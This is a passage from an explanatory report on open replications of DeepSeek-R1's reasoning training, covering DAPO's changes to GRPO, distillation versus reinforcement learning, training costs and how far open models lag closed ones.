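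ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University followed on 17 March with *DAPO* (2025), which started from the same Qwen model. The paper is the most informative of the replications because it measures the effect of what DeepSeek's report had left out. With GRPO as published, the team reached only 30 per cent on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details. After several changes, its model reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

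### What the researchers changed in GRPO

The team added its changes one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30% |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + allow larger increases in probability | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + drop questions with no difference in reward | 50% |

Two changes deal with answer length. Training limits how long an answer can be, and an answer cut off at the limit normally counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. The team first excluded such answers from training, then added a penalty that grows between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, and an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

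The team also loosened clipping. The usual upper limit of 20 per cent never affects words that are already very likely, but a word with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent before further gains stop counting, so clipping holds back unusual choices. After the answers to some questions became nearly identical in early runs, the team raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and left the lower one at 20.

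DeepSeek's clipping value of 10, which Zhibin Gou had proposed, loosened the limit much further. The January report had not given the value, so other groups had to find out for themselves that the usual limit was too tight.

The change to token weights corrects a bias towards short answers. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, long, repetitive answers are penalized too little. Counting every token equally added only one point, but *DAPO* reports that it made training more stable.

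The largest improvement, eight points, came from discarding questions that the model always or never solved, from which it learns nothing under GRPO. The team kept sampling until the batch was full of questions that the model solved only some of the time. Many of the answers generated this way are never used in training, so halving the number of steps saves less than half the computing. The gain might have been smaller if the team had made this change first, since the table shows each change on top of the earlier ones.

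*DAPO* also made checking more reliable by having a language model rewrite 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. This problem set later helped Open-R1.

Another group proposed removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This division gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. It multiplies the advantage by about four if one of 16 answers is right, but only by two if eight are right. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* reports that the group's 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, the best result for an open replication of that size at the time.

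Not all of these fixes carry over between projects. Tunstall found that excluding cut-off answers was essential for stability, but that raising the clipping limit and removing the division hardly affected the rewards. He used a smaller model, different problems and short runs. In spring 2025, a team replicating R1 could draw on about half a dozen published fixes but still had to test which ones it needed.

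### Why most projects chose imitation

*DeepSeek-R1* had already compared reinforcement learning with training on R1's solutions, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for both. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model only matched QwQ-32B-Preview. The model trained on R1's solutions scored higher on every test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
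|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 90.6% | 54.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation also takes less computation. If DeepSeek used the same batch size as for R1-Zero, 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning required over five million answers, all written by the model during training. The distilled model learned from about 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek produced once and could reuse for all six of its small models. The model also learns more from each example, because a written solution shows it what every next token should be, while reinforcement learning gives it a single score for the whole answer. It can even learn from solutions to problems that it would never have solved by itself.

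*DAPO* scored 50 per cent, above the 47.0 that DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning but far below the 72.6 it got from distillation. The claim in Tunstall's logbook that *DAPO* surpassed the distilled model in mathematics is therefore wrong.

Some groups trained reasoning models on very few examples. A team led by Stanford researchers trained s1 on 1,000 questions, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, with solutions from Google's Gemini. According to Hugging Face's February report, s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. Part of the gain came from a change made while the model was answering. Whenever it was about to stop too early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its text, which made it continue and often correct itself. Another project, LIMO, used only 817 examples. Its researchers suggest that a model that has already learned a subject in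 pretraining only needs examples of how to apply that knowledge at length.

OpenThoughts ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best large dataset. According to *OpenThoughts*, its OpenThinker2-32B was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. The project later trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples, replacing R1 as the teacher with QwQ-32B, a newer and much smaller reasoning model from Qwen.

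Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models, noting that it could improve them substantially. DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, applied it to the smallest of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 40,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 29 to 43.1 per cent, close to o1-preview's score. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team also applied reinforcement learning to the 14-billion-parameter version, raising its accuracy on the same test from 69.7 to 75.2 per cent.

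The table lists the main projects with the costs that their developers gave.

| Project | Date in 2025 | Starting model | Training material | AIME 2024 | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning from a base model** | | | | | |
| TinyZero | January | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | not tested | under $30 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | February | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1% | not given |
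| DAPO | March | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50% | not given |
| **Reinforcement learning after distillation** | | | | | |
| DeepScaleR | February | R1's distilled 1.5B model | 40,000 problems | 43.1% | about $4,500 |
| **Imitation** | | | | | |
| Sky-T1 | January | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | under $450 |
| s1 | January | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions from Gemini | 56.7% | about 7 GPU-hours |
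| OpenR1-Distill-7B | May | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 solutions from R1 | 52.7% | not given |

The stated costs cover only the final training run, not the pretraining of the Qwen models, failed experiments or salaries. For the imitation projects, they also leave out the cost of developing the teacher model. Sky-T1 reached a level slightly below o1-preview's for $450 only because Alibaba had already paid for both its base model and its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepScaleR's $4,500 run similarly depended on R1, because its starting model had been trained on R1's solutions.

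Sky-T1 came out ten days before R1, so imitation was already possible without DeepSeek. R1 was a stronger teacher, with visible reasoning and a licence that explicitly permitted distillation. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (January 2026) says that distillation had become routine engineering work and that many teams no longer had to train massive models from scratch to get strong reasoning.

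Distillation spreads existing capabilities quickly, but new ones still depend on someone training a stronger teacher model. Student models mostly approach their teacher's level without exceeding it, apart from narrow cases such as Open-R1's competitive programming model. DeepSeek concludes that going further may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Volunteers and fully open pipelines

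Leela Zero's closest counterpart is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect released in May 2025. Contributors in different places ran the model on their own GPUs and sent in its answers, and central machines used those answers to update the weights. Leela Zero divided the work in the same way. This division suits reinforcement learning because generating answers takes most of the computing, and each answer can be generated separately. Prime Intellect also had to check that contributors had run the model and not made up their results.

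INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, already a strong reasoning model, rather than from a base model. Its training raised the AIME 2024 score by only about two points. Leela Zero's volunteers, by contrast, began with a network that played at random. INTELLECT-2 shows that scattered computers can do this kind of training, but not that they can produce a reasoning model from scratch.

Its contributors also needed better hardware than Leela Zero's, who could use ordinary home computers. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes, more than a gaming graphics card can hold. R1 needs 16 data-centre GPUs just to run at Hugging Face's settings. Few hobbyists can help with models of this size.

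No project corresponds to KataGo, which reached the level of earlier programs with a fiftieth of the computation. *DAPO* and Open-Reasoner-Zero come closest because they published efficiency improvements that others could build on. Their savings are much smaller or harder to verify, and apply only to the last part of training.

The nearest equivalent in openness is Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025. Ai2 published the pretraining text, the code, the data for every later stage and models saved along the way, so outsiders can follow how a reasoning model was trained from the start. The 32-billion-parameter version scores close to R1 on AIME 2024. Ai2 estimates that training it would have cost $2.75 million at market prices, which includes pretraining, unlike the figures for Sky-T1 and DeepScaleR.

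Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on solutions written by other reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and R1, before applying reinforcement learning. The full recipe is public, but anyone who follows it also relies on those models.

Other developers have since opened much of their pipelines. K2 Think V2 comes with its full datasets. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models beat R1 on most benchmarks and come with a detailed recipe. But Nvidia released only 8 to 10 trillion of the 25 trillion pretraining tokens it used and left out most of the code, so anyone repeating the run would have to find replacements for both.

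### R1-level reasoning without R1's outputs

Outsiders reproduced o1-preview's mathematical ability from an open base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero passed o1-preview's 44.6 per cent on AIME 2024 on 18 February 2025, 159 days after OpenAI's announcement, and *DAPO* passed it by a wider margin after 186 days. Both projects published everything needed to repeat the reinforcement learning. Neither could have learned from R1, because both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base model, which was released four months before R1 existed. They matched o1-preview only in mathematics, however, and Qwen2.5's training data remains private.

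R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, 30 points above *DAPO*'s result. Three models come near R1's score in different ways.

QwQ-32B, which Qwen released on 5 March 2025, scored 79.5 per cent. Qwen built it on the same open base model that *DAPO* used, but Qwen had also made that base model. It did not publish the data or the full method, so outsiders can't tell whether QwQ-32B was trained on any of R1's solutions. The release came only 44 days after R1, so Qwen must have done much of the work before R1 came out.

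Mistral's Magistral Medium, from June 2025, is better evidence of independence, because Mistral trained it by reinforcement learning without solutions from other reasoning models. Mistral reported a score of 73.6 per cent and described the method in detail, but it started from its own closed base model, so nobody else can repeat the run.

Olmo 3 has an open base model and a complete public recipe, but it learned from other models' solutions. None of these projects therefore combines an open base, a public recipe, R1-level results and independence from R1 and similar models. The most direct test of DeepSeek's paper would be to run reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which anyone can download, but none of the projects did this. The most likely reason is that few groups have the hardware, and those that do gain little from reproducing a model they can already download.

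The experiment also gets harder to do cleanly over time. Since January 2025, people have posted large amounts of R1's reasoning online, and developers now often add reasoning examples to the last part of pretraining. A base model made since then may have learned from R1 before any reinforcement learning begins. Qwen2.5 avoids this problem but is now old, and its 32-billion-parameter version may be too small to reach R1's level by reinforcement learning alone.

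## The cost of the reinforcement learning, then and since

Few outside groups had the hardware to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the full 671-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek needed that hardware for less than two weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the computing time for each part of the work and prices it at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Part of the work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
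|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 to imitate | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of its H100 chip with slower links between chips. DeepSeek ran 512 of them at a time, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1. More than two thirds of the bill therefore went to R1-Zero. R1 was cheaper partly because it could start from R1-Zero's solutions.

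### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest cost missing from the R1 bill is that of training the base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put the main training run at about $5.6 million, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives around $6 million at the same hourly price. DeepSeek's figure corresponds to about 2.8 million GPU-hours, 19 times as many as the whole R1 bill covers.

DeepSeek's cost figure also leaves out its trials. The company tested the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and says the promising results gave it the confidence to scale up. The figure also excludes failed runs on smaller models, abandoned experiments with tree search and step grading, salaries, annotators' pay and the purchase of the chips.

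Outsiders can't add up the cost of the experiments that came before the final runs, but the rent on the cluster gives a sense of scale. At $2 per GPU-hour, 512 GPUs cost about $9 million a year, 30 times the R1 bill. If DeepSeek ran experiments on a cluster that size for even a few months beforehand, they cost far more than the final runs. Epoch AI notes that even the relatively open developers publish nothing about their research costs.

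The final runs were still cheaper than informed outsiders had expected. In January 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed its GPU hours, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining, and had generated about 2 trillion tokens. The settings DeepSeek later published rule out the token figure. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, about a tenth of Erdil's estimate, and R1's shorter run could not have made up the difference. Estimates of what closed companies spend on this stage rest on even less information, so they could easily be wrong by as much.

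### Seventeen GPU-years beside the Go runs

The 147,000 GPU-hours equal 16.8 GPU-years on H800s. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used about 74 GPU-years and KataGo 1.4, but on V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, a V100 can do at most about 125 trillion operations a second and an H800 about 1,000 trillion, so one H800-year is worth up to eight V100-years.

| Run | Chip-years | Equivalent in V100-years |
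|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 19-day run | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ELF OpenGo | 74 | 74 |
| R1-Zero | 11.5 | 92 |
| Whole R1 bill | 16.8 | 134 |
| DeepSeek-V3, main run | 320 | 2,560 |

By this conversion, R1's training compute equals 1.8 ELF runs, or 96 KataGo runs. The conversion may overstate R1's total, because a language model writes one token at a time, and the chip often spends longer reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them. An H800 reads memory only about 3.7 times as fast as a V100. Using that ratio instead, R1's total is 62 V100-years, slightly less than ELF's. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates. Google's TPUs don't convert as cleanly, so the table omits AlphaZero and Minigo.

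The reinforcement learning alone therefore looks like a 2018 Go replication. It took about as much computing as ELF and a similar number of checked attempts, with 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero compared with 20 million games for ELF and 4.2 million for KataGo. Either was affordable for a well-funded company but not for a university department.

Including the base model, R1's training took about 2,700 V100-years, or as much computing as 36 ELF runs. ELF needed no pretraining, so all its computing went into self-play. A follower needed only one twentieth of R1's reported computing if it could download a base model, but all of it if it had to pretrain one.

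### Ten times more for o3

OpenAI has said that it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to the reinforcement learning. In a livestream introducing o3, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME scores against compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25 per cent with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total could hardly have solved any AIME problems, so the compute axis must leave out pretraining.

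The same chart helps explain why small replications looked so impressive in early 2025. As on OpenAI's earlier charts, the first gains took the least compute. If o3 used ten times as much training compute as the finished o1, then the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a thousandth as much as the finished one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what o1's training cost, but if it was close to R1's, training that earliest version cost a few hundred dollars.

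Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a similar account in January 2025, in an essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every company was spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He expected companies to raise their spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He may have been guessing about other companies, but he knew Anthropic's plans.

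Developers who followed the leaders could still do reinforcement learning with little compute. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours of it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with scores comparable to R1's. This was almost exactly as much as DeepSeek used for its two models, and less than 1 per cent of what pretraining the original base model had taken. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 8 answers to each of 64 problems per step. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, the model generated some 460 million tokens, and this stage used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of pretraining. Both models had first learned from other reasoning models' solutions, Nvidia's from R1 and Microsoft's from OpenAI's o3-mini. These figures therefore cover only the compute needed to finish a distilled model and can't be used to estimate how much a leading developer needs.

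Epoch AI expected the fast growth to be brief. It assumed that reasoning training would keep growing tenfold every three to five months until it matched the largest training runs of any kind, which use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

Starting from DeepSeek's disclosed hours instead of Erdil's estimate leads to the same conclusion. Training the two models took 142,000 GPU-hours. At 30 per cent of a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a quarter of Erdil's estimate. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> from there requires growth by a factor of about 650, or 2.8 tenfold increases. At four months each, those would take 11 months instead of 9. If the trend held, leading companies had used up the easy growth by some time in 2026.

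Evidence that it held is indirect. *How well does RL scale*, an online essay, compares how many tokens models need to reach the same score. OpenAI used ten times more reinforcement learning to train o3 than o1, and the improvement was about as large as o1 would have gained from writing three times as many tokens. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, improved on o3 by a similar amount, since o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match it on software and science tests. The essay takes this as a sign of another tenfold increase, but OpenAI had not disclosed one, and a better base model or better training problems could have had the same effect.

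If both increases are real and o1's reinforcement learning cost about as much as R1's, then o3's cost around $3 million and GPT-5's around $30 million, before any spending on training environments. These figures are guesses based on other guesses, but they fit Amodei's forecast better than the idea that this stage will stay cheap. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, more than seven times its equally speculative figure for GPT-5.

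A company that has done a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning might match the leader's answers by letting its model write three times as much. It would spend less on training but more on every question a customer asks. That suits a company that wants a high benchmark score more than one that has to serve millions of people with scarce chips.

### Open models against a moving target

ELF OpenGo only had to beat the best human players, who were not getting much stronger, but by the time a developer of reasoning models reaches o1's level, the leading models have improved further. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

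The table uses Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 to compare each of five open models with a strong closed model that was already available when the open model came out.

| Open model | Released | Score | Closed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147.4 |
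| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 154.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.7 |

In eleven months the open models gained 9 points and the closed ones 10, so the open models improved about as fast but did not catch up. o1 scores 142.7 on a closely related list, so the updated R1 had reached o1's level by May 2025, and all the later models in the table score higher.

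Turning a gap in points into months requires a rule. Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, so K2.6 could count as eight months behind. It could also count as five months behind, because no closed model was clearly better than K2.6 until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. Epoch AI uses the second approach. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better.

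The word "significantly" also shortens the gap, because the scores have wide margins of error (148 to 159 for K2.6, for instance). Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. By this lenient standard, open models were four months behind on average from 1 January to 28 May 2026. If an open model must have the higher central score to count, the average rises to six months. The gap in points over the same period was 8, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months.

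Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have independently measured the gap. The table's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from CAISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) provides the overall comparison for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. UK AISI measured that model's cyber skills. The other figures are Epoch AI's, including its October 2025 average and its two most recent results.

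| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | all open and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | all open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | open models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
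| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't form a trend, because they cover different skills and use different rules. UK AISI says the cyber gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it found in earlier internal tests. Epoch AI's general index shows the overall gap widening slightly. Every figure since the start of 2026 falls between four and eight months, which is at least as long as R1's lag behind o1-preview.

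### Where DeepSeek V4 fell behind

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public.

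CAISI treats the models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, each plus or minus 28. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points gives it 14 times V4's odds of success, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

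| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | about 32% |

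The difference has almost disappeared in competition mathematics, where R1 first caught up with o1. But both models are near the maximum score, so their results are weak evidence of which is better. The large gaps are in hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting whole programs.

A program can check the results in those subjects too. PortBench runs hidden tests on the rewritten program, and a hacking challenge has a definite solution. Followers therefore need more than a mechanical check to catch up quickly. Tasks like PortBench's take many steps, and training on them requires suitable environments and a lot of computing for each attempt. DeepSeek may also have prepared for the public tests but not the private ones. CAISI's results can't separate these explanations.

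GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, shows the same pattern. Zhipu placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 41.7 per cent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.8's 60.7 per cent and no better than DeepSeek V4. CAISI still considered it probably the most capable open model at its release.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 divided opinion more sharply in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. It also ranked above Opus 4.8 on text at a 40 per cent lower cost. The two governments' joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. Front-end coding is a narrow skill, and a model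 can lead in it while trailing by months in another, so these results do not show that China had erased America's lead, as the headline claimed.

Open models can also do harm even if they lag by several months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

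### The accusation of industrial-scale distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. US officials had raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu. According to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Americans warned that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

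A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation is common and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples.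 Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper written with the delivery company Meituan, researchers used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem.

A former Alibaba engineer explained that a Chinese team can ask an American model one expensive question, then keep the answer and train on it repeatedly, which helps when computing is scarce.

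These examples show that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models, but not how much the leading Chinese models depend on them. Most of the student models in the documents are small, and GPT-4o was an old teacher model by 2026. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A company that trained its flagship model on millions of answers from hidden accounts probably wouldn't describe this in a paper, so the lack of such a paper is weak evidence that no company has done it.

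The American claim also depends on the gap having narrowed. UK AISI's cyber tests support this, but Epoch AI's index does not. Even if the gap has not narrowed, distillation could still be keeping followers from falling further behind as leaders spend more.

Kimi K3 has served as evidence for both sides. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak cyber results as some support for the charge, since a model trained on another's answers might be strong at common tasks and weak at others. Interconnects drew the opposite conclusion from K3's strength. The cyber results fit either view, because Moonshot may have copied skills unevenly or may just have trained less on hacking.

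The length of the lag doesn't help decide the matter either. Four to eight months is enough time for a company to distil a newly released model, by collecting its answers and training on them, or to work out a similar method for itself.

### Followers with a fraction of the computing

Chinese developers have kept their distance from the leading models constant while using much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 and 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2.5 by January 2026, less than twice as many. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 11 times the K2.5 figure. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index, well inside the margin of error.

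Spending alone doesn't explain a difference that large. Better algorithms, a good choice of training problems and distillation could all contribute, but the estimates don't separate their effects. The estimates may also leave out some of the reinforcement learning, which developers rarely describe in detail.

American restrictions on chip sales limit how far Chinese companies can raise their spending. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's chip production is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

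They used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units. The heat these units can remove limits how much power the computers can draw, which they put at 286 megawatts for four buildings. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that three of the buildings were running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison is between the largest sites and is a weaker guide to the two countries' totals.

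Even Horinger has far more chips than training of R1's size needs. They could in principle supply 147,000 GPU-hours in under two hours, though reinforcement learning can't run that fast because each update has to wait for answers from the latest model.

A reinforcement learning stage of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which Epoch AI expected the fast growth to end, would take about 93 million H100-hours at 30 per cent of peak speed. That would occupy all of Horinger for 48 days, or all of Colossus 2 for three to four days. Horinger also serves other customers. A Chinese company with a similar site could finish one such run, but it would have little computing time left for the experiments that show which run is worth doing.
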